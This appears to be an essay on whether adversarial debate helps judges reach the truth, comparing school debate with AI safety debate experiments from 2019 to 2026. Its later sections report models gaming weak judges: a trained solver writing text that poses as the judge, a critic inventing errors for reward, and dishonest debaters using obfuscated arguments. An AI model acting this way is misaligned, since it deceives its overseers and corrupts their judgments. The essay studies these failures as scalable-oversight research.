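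Counts of how often teams leave the topic can mislead. One former debater reviewed the semifinals and finals of the Tournament of Champions, a major high school event, from 2015 to 2023. She found critical theory in about two thirds of the policy rounds and almost half of the Lincoln-Douglas rounds. Another former debater objected that when he competed, around 2010, the negative routinely opened with several unrelated arguments, saw which one the affirmative answered worst, and dropped the others. Many of the rounds she counted may therefore contain only a minute of critical theory, included in case the other team answered it badly.

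That habit is a problem for anyone who wants the truth, because the argument the opponent answers worst may be sound or may just be one they had no file prepared for.

Drift also has causes other than the desire to win. *Fifty years national debate tournament*, a history of the event, says the changes came about as debate adapted to the educational, political and intellectual climate. It says the "radical" innovators of the tournament's early decades did little more than alter the structure of a case. The *NDT Book* likewise describes a long argument about what debate is for and whom it excludes. Some teams left the topic because they thought it was the wrong thing to discuss, and would perhaps have done so even if it made them lose rounds. An AI system trained only on verdicts has no such motive, so this part of the history is a poor guide to what it would learn.

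### The case for competition

Baldwin's account also contains evidence in debate's favour. He called his four years of Lincoln-Douglas the most academically valuable experience of high school, and credited it with making him a better researcher, reader and thinker. He thought earlier judges had mostly rewarded those skills. He used to tell students who were upset about a loss that they had only themselves to blame, but stopped because he no longer thought it was true.

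The former policy debater who questioned the count of critical theory gives an example of competition exposing a bad argument. He once argued that a plan would make some problem worse and, three arguments later, that the problem was actually a good thing. Together, the two arguments supported the plan. He lost, and the loss stung enough that he thinks he never made the mistake again. He compares policy debate to fencing, which nobody would recommend as self-defence but which trains a real skill. In debate, that skill is seeing how arguments fit together.

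An opponent can easily expose a contradiction like this because the judge can see it without knowing anything about the topic. Showing a lay judge that a consistent story is false is much harder. So the best examples of competition exposing weak arguments involve mistakes in reasoning, and they give less reason to expect competition to expose false factual claims.

Evidence from public debates is also encouraging up to a point. Open to Debate, an American organisation, polls its audiences before and after each event and awards the win to the side that gains more support. In its analysis of the results, the organisation reports that audiences change their minds "quite a bit" and that good arguments make a difference. Listeners who change their minds are at least not just voting for their old opinions. But they may have moved away from the truth, and the scoring favours the side that starts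 with less support, since a side that begins with 80% of the audience can gain at most 20 percentage points.

A different defence answers the charge that debate trains students to reason towards an assigned conclusion. *Debating Debate*, from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, replies that debaters and non-debaters alike gather, interpret and remember information in ways that suit them. For example, people tend to support a policy when told their own party proposed it and to oppose it when told the other party did. If everyone reasons with an agenda, an opponent with the contrary agenda may be useful. This is a fair answer to the charge, but it only supports hearing both sides and doesn't show which side will win.

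Africa and Elasky were answering a proposal by a former high school debater, who concedes that many of the arguments in policy rounds are ridiculous. He still sees the formats as the product of decades of refinement by people trying to stop others gaming them, and he would respond to each new trick with a better rule, such as the ban on new arguments in rebuttals. But the same decades also produced the tactics that Baldwin and Elasky describe, so it isn't clear that the rules have kept ahead of the gaming.

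### Norms, judges and opponents

Much of this testimony is about judging norms, so not all of it counts against adversarial argument. Policy teams can leave the resolution behind because their format's norms let them debate the rules, and a judge who tries to be a blank slate will accept the stronger case for changing them. AI developers can fix the question and tell the judge to ignore everything else. Lists of trivial objections also depend on a judging norm, the strong one about unanswered claims.

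The world championships' rules discourage spreading, but Africa, who competed in parliamentary formats, still saw people speak very quickly because judges rewarded it. A written norm evidently has limited effect if judges are impressed by something else.

Debaters would probably misuse "structural reasons" under any set of rules. Judges need a quick way to recognise a good argument, and debaters can learn to produce whatever sign judges look for, even when the argument is missing. This can happen without an opponent, since the model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic also learned to favour its judge's approval over accuracy. The cause in both cases is a reward that depends on an imperfect judge. An opponent who can point out that the structural reasons are missing should reduce the problem somewhat.

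Adversarial argument has drawbacks that no judging norm removes. A debater who wants to win has a reason to keep quiet about evidence that hurts her case, and a critic who is never rewarded for agreeing will attack even a correct answer. A judge has to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit of exposing flaws that only a motivated opponent would have looked for. Baldwin's recollections suggest that the benefit can outweigh the drawbacks when the judges are good, since he remembers the same format working well a decade earlier. However, he was also winning in those years, which may have colored his memory.

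Tournament organizers could separate the two causes with a fairly simple experiment. They would choose questions with known answers, brief the debaters on the facts and assign sides at random. Two panels would then judge each debate, one told to count unanswered claims as true and the other told to decide which answer was correct. The difference between the panels' verdicts would measure the effect of the norm, and the second panel's verdicts would give an estimate of t for that kind of judge and question.

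## Does truth win when skilled debaters argue questions with known answers?

AI safety researchers have held debates on questions with known answers since 2019, first between people and later between language models. The honest side has done well in some of these experiments and badly in others. Mixed results are to be expected, because on some questions the honest side loses even if both debaters argue perfectly.

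### When the most persuasive answer is accurate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simplified debate that works as follows:

1. The world consists of a long list of facts. Both debaters know all of them, while the judge knows only how likely each one is.
2. The answer to the question depends on some of the facts. Each debater gives an answer.
3. The debaters take turns revealing one fact at a time, until each has revealed N. The judge can check any one of these facts, so lying about them doesn't pay.
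4. The judge draws a conclusion from the facts she has heard, and the debater whose answer is closer to it does better.

N represents the judge's patience. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, an honest debater can reveal all of them alone, so the truth wins. With one more fact, the debate can end in a completely wrong answer even if both debaters play perfectly.

Suppose a machine is safe only if all ten of its parts work, and all ten do. The judge starts out thinking that each part has a 50% chance of working. If N is four, the honest debater can show that four parts work, while the dishonest one reveals facts about something else. The judge has learned nothing about the other six, so she puts the chance that the machine is safe at 1 in 64.

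Other questions make the judge change her mind repeatedly, such as a question about a court case in which each appeal reversed the previous ruling. The judge thinks a further appeal is unlikely, so she confidently switches sides each time a debater reveals one. If there are more appeals than the debaters have time to reveal, the last speaker wins.

A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that happens to have a solution. The passport objection in the holiday debate was one such problem, though Bob needed only one turn to answer it. If each problem takes several facts to answer, the judge runs out of patience before the honest debater finishes, which is much the way spreading works.

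The model gives better results for questions that people settle by weighing pros and cons, such as which car to buy, as long as the pieces of evidence are independent of each other. Each debater then presents its strongest evidence, and speaking order makes no difference. But the judge can still reach the wrong answer if she lacks the patience to hear enough evidence. Suppose 20 facts each favour the truth by odds of 2 to 1, and three facts each favour the falsehood by 8 to 1. Together, the facts favour the truth by 2,048 to 1. If each debater can present only three, the judge favours the falsehood by 64 to 1. She has to hear ten facts from the honest debater before she favours the truth.

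Kovařík and Carey warn, based on their model, that a debate probably isn't tracking the truth if swapping the speaking order makes a big difference to who wins.

The judge in the model mistakenly treats the facts as if they had turned up by chance. A better judge would ask why the dishonest debater never pointed to a broken part of the machine. The model also leaves out broad claims, such as Alice's count of the primes in half the range, which the judge can accept because Bob doesn't challenge it. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to debate's success. Their results therefore apply best to a judge who counts only evidence she has seen.

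### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Experiments on debate can support three different claims:

1. A judge does better with a debate than without one.
2. The honest debater wins more than half the time.
3. Honesty remains the best strategy when training rewards debaters for winning.

If one debater always defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, the honest debater's win rate equals the judge's accuracy. An accuracy of 80% is a big improvement for a judge who would otherwise have guessed, but a decline for one who would have scored 85% alone. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged debates for Carro and colleagues, the honest side won nearly four in five, but the judge was, if anything, less accurate than it had been before reading them.

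A high win rate for honest debaters also doesn't show that honesty would survive training. Suppose 95 out of 100 dishonest debaters lose 85% of their debates, while the other five have found a trick that wins 70% of the time. Honest debaters would still win 82% of debates overall, but a system trained to win would learn the trick.

### Physics problems and short debates

The physics debates at OpenAI in 2019 gave little support to any of these claims. Barnes and colleagues took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of simple problems with counterintuitive answers. Dishonest debaters often evaded even very capable judges, first by dodging questions and later with obfuscated arguments. The experiments were small and meant to expose weaknesses in the rules, so they don't yield a meaningful win rate, but they show that an honest debater can know the right answer and still fail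 to get it across.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two studies of debates over hard reading comprehension questions. Judges had 90 seconds with a long passage and also saw arguments for opposing answers to a question about it. In the first study, each side made a single argument. In the second, *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, each side could also reply once. Neither kind of debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

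### Debaters from a university team

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection and got a much better result. The questions were about science fiction stories and were hard enough that most people with only 45 seconds to look at the story had got them wrong. Both debaters read the story, but the judge never saw it.

A coin flip decided who defended the right answer and who defended a tempting wrong one. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

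log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue.

One debate was about a spy story in which a Russian agent called Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The honest debater argued that Pashkov wanted the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plan, and the dishonest debater argued that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov as favouring "any disturbance close to the United States", and the judge's confidence in the wrong answer rose from 50% to 70%. The honest debater then quoted a later scene in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge finished 99% sure of the right answer, partly because the dishonest debater hadn't contested this evidence. In a consultancy on the same question, where one debater argued for the wrong answer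 without an opponent, the judge got it wrong.

Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies, some argued by people and some by GPT-4. All the judges were human. The table shows how often they were right.

| | People arguing | GPT-4 arguing |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% |

The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy with people was narrowly statistically significant. The judges couldn't read the stories, so nearly all of them started close to 50%. The 84% is therefore evidence both that debate helps the judge and that the honest side usually wins. If the two sides were equally skilled, it corresponds to a truth advantage of about 1.7 in the previous section's model.

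The judges were overconfident, however. When they gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, they were right 88% of the time. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates between people and −1.24 after consultancies with a human consultant. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1, which is worse than the debate average but better than the consultancy average.

Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team who had competed for at least a year. Six were members of the research team, three of whom had also competed, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. Michael and colleagues wanted skilled people to stand in for future AI systems. They found that truth can win between practised debaters, but they don't report whether the experienced debaters argued or judged better than the others, so the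 study doesn't show that practice helps truth win.

The comparison with GPT-4 comes closest to testing the effect of debaters' skill. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, as one would hope if skill favours truth only when there is an opponent. But these differences could be due to chance, and GPT-4 was a poor liar. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

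About 24 debates between people ended in a wrong verdict, often for more than one reason. In 11, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In nine, the judge missed a clear argument the honest debater made. In eight, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching which side they favored, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's final reasoning. More patient judges would fix the last problem. More skilled debaters might fix the first, but greater skill would also help the dishonest debaters, who may have given up too easily or missed strategies that would have worked.

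Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues relaxed this rule because even an honest debater might misread a story, and told judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. A norm against lying formed anyway, and judges usually turned sharply against anyone caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes hurt the honest side, when an honest debater had made a mistake or when the dishonest one convinced the judge that the honest one was lying. In at least one debate, the debater with the right answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

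Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had not. Their debates could always go on for another round, so the other debater could always answer a lie. Their judges could ask questions. And their judges depended on the debaters for everything they knew about the story, whereas the earlier judges could skim it and may have paid little attention to the arguments. All three changed at once, so we can't tell from the two sets of results which mattered most.

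### More persuasive debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with language models as debaters. The table shows the judges' accuracy when the most persuasive models debated.

| Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Weaker language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

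Researchers made a debater more persuasive by having it write several versions of an argument and keeping the one that a judge model found most convincing. Different judges then decided the debates. These judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the models improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. This is the best evidence so far that the advantage of arguing for the right answer can grow as debaters become more skilled, at least when the judge can't see the text being debated.

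In their 2024 experiments with AI models, Kenton and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference and that one round worked about as well as three. So the hidden story is probably the main reason Michael and colleagues got a better result than Parrish and colleagues, although people may make better use of questions and extra rounds than the models did.

If the judge can't see the text, part of debate's benefit is that someone quotes the relevant passage. But the amount of quotation can't explain debate's lead over consultancy. In the New York experiment, judges did better with debaters, who revealed 3.5% of the story on average, than with human consultants, who revealed 5.8%. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the scene that matters, which an opposing debater would have a reason to quote. In about half of the consultancies that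 ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

A debate experiment can fail if the debaters are bad at defending wrong answers. Researchers at New York University tried debates about the output of short computer programs, with judges who had never programmed. They gave up after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions, according to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*.

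### Code and puzzles in full view of the judge

Hiding a text from the judge creates a knowledge gap that anyone could close by showing the judge the text. Supervision is harder when the judge can see the whole problem but can't reliably solve it. The research group Palaestra Research published two studies of this case in 2026, with nearly opposite results.

Elasky and Nakasako reported the first in February, in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks*. Debaters wrote their own solutions to programming tasks and to ARC-AGI puzzles, which ask the solver to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The judge saw either two solutions or one solution and a critic, and could rule that all the debaters were right or that all were wrong. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge.

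Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one. A judge that saw the solutions without speeches did as well or better in nearly every condition. The judges were too willing to approve solutions. In programming debates between two GPT-5-mini solvers, the judge approved 90% of wrong solutions, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% with no speeches. When both solutions were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy.

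Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. A tournament judge can legitimately assume this because somebody has to win the round. This judge could reject both debaters but seldom did.

The study's one encouraging result came when debaters wrote four versions of each speech and used the highest-scoring one. Debate then improved on the ARC puzzles, while consultancy barely changed. This was debate's only win, by 80.1% to 75.0% with one solver and a critic.

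Elasky later recommended the group's newer work over this study. He said that the two-solution format doesn't reward debaters for engaging with each other, that the programming dataset was broken, and that the puzzles were badly matched to the models' ability. But the group had repaired the dataset before using it, after finding faulty tests in 171 of its 1,140 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. Even so, both GPT-5-mini solvers were right in 82% of the programming rounds, which left them little to argue about. The two-solution format can't fully explain debate's losses, since debate also lost five of the eight comparisons that had one solver and a critic.

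The second study, "Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models", came out in May. Elasky and colleagues used only the format with one solver and a critic, who could agree or disagree with the solution. They chose harder programming tasks, a newer set of ARC puzzles and mostly stronger models. They also changed the measure to macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones. If 80% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is useless but still 80% accurate. It would score only 44 out of 100 on macro-F1.

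| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
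| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairs that gained, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. On the programming tasks, extra computation doesn't explain the gains, because adding a second consultant didn't close the gap. The size of the gain is less certain, because simpler instructions for the judge cut it to 7.3 points for the Qwen3.5 pair.

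Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the judges in those pairs had worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after a debate, when it tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. There were only five pairs, and the other two met neither condition, so the study can't show which condition matters more.

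Results with a stronger judge support the first explanation. When a model as strong as the debaters replaced Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the judge's score after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the score after debate stayed at about 83. Debate's lead shrank to about three points because the stronger judge needed a critic less.

This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. The Qwen3-4B judge that gained nothing in May was also one of the two judges in February, and the other was a small model too. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds mathematics, reports that the same three stronger pairs improved across the tasks. The group now attributes the difference to a minimum level of ability in the judge. That ability can't simply be skill at solving the problems, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight on its own and still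 gained a great deal.

These gains did not depend on hidden text, so debate can help a judge without giving it new documents. But they are weaker support for adversarial argument than they seem. After a debate, the successful judges scored within three points of the critic itself, so they could have done nearly as well by copying its opinion. The critic was also closer to an honest second opinion than to a debater trying to win by any means, because it was not trained to win, was free to agree, and made most of its mistakes by approving wrong solutions.

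For the same reason, the May study gives no win rate for honesty against lying. The best evidence on how often honesty wins comes from debates with hidden texts. In Carro and colleagues' debates on scientific topics, which had no hidden texts, the honest side won only 57.6% of the time before human judges.

### Training debaters to win

Most of these debaters were told to win but not trained to. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show that such training could make a judge more accurate. They used the questions about hidden stories and trained a model on its own debates to prefer the speeches that judges found more convincing. They expected this to work as long as a model gets better at refuting arguments as it gets better at making them.

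The result suggests that arguing for the correct answer can remain an advantage after some training. But the model had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so it could not learn to choose the correct answer because doing so wins more often. A better test would let the debater choose which answer to defend.

In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 mathematics experiments, Bob criticises Alice's solution. With Bob as critic, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she only had to convince the judge. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between training Alice alone and training her on the correct answers. Having a critic also prevented the later drop in accuracy that occurred when Alice trained alone. Without a critic, she learned to write comments in her solutions as if she were the judge, and by the later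 stages of training she did this almost every time.

Alice's correct answers may show only that she became better at mathematics, not that she became more honest. Kenton and colleagues therefore also told her to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes revealed it with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, she began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, because that was the easier way to win. This happened with or without a critic, but when the judge was weak and there was no critic, she later learned to fool the judge instead. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because an instruction is probably easier to abandon than a dishonest habit from earlier training.

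Training had the opposite effect on Bob. His instructions described him as an honest broker who should confirm a correct solution, and early in training he often did. He gradually stopped because he earned more reward whenever Alice lost. Some of his objections identified real gaps in her reasoning, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge and told Bob to mislead it, he invented errors, and training did not correct this.

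A further experiment shows that a debater can know the truth without being able to convince a judge of it. With Alice's solutions fixed, Bob learned reasonably well to say which were correct. When his reward depended instead on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too erratic to learn from or too hard to persuade.

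Irving and colleagues hoped that training would make honesty the best strategy for both debaters. So far, this seems to work for the debater who proposes an answer to a mathematics problem, when the length of the critic's arguments is limited. The critics in the MATS project behaved much like Bob.

It is also unclear how much the competition itself contributes. When Arcadia Alignment selected programming solutions for the judge's approval alone, the solutions became less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. But on all three kinds of task, selecting critiques for their success against the solver brought no measurable gain over simply prompting a critic. The researchers think harder questions, or stronger selection of the solutions, might still reveal a benefit.
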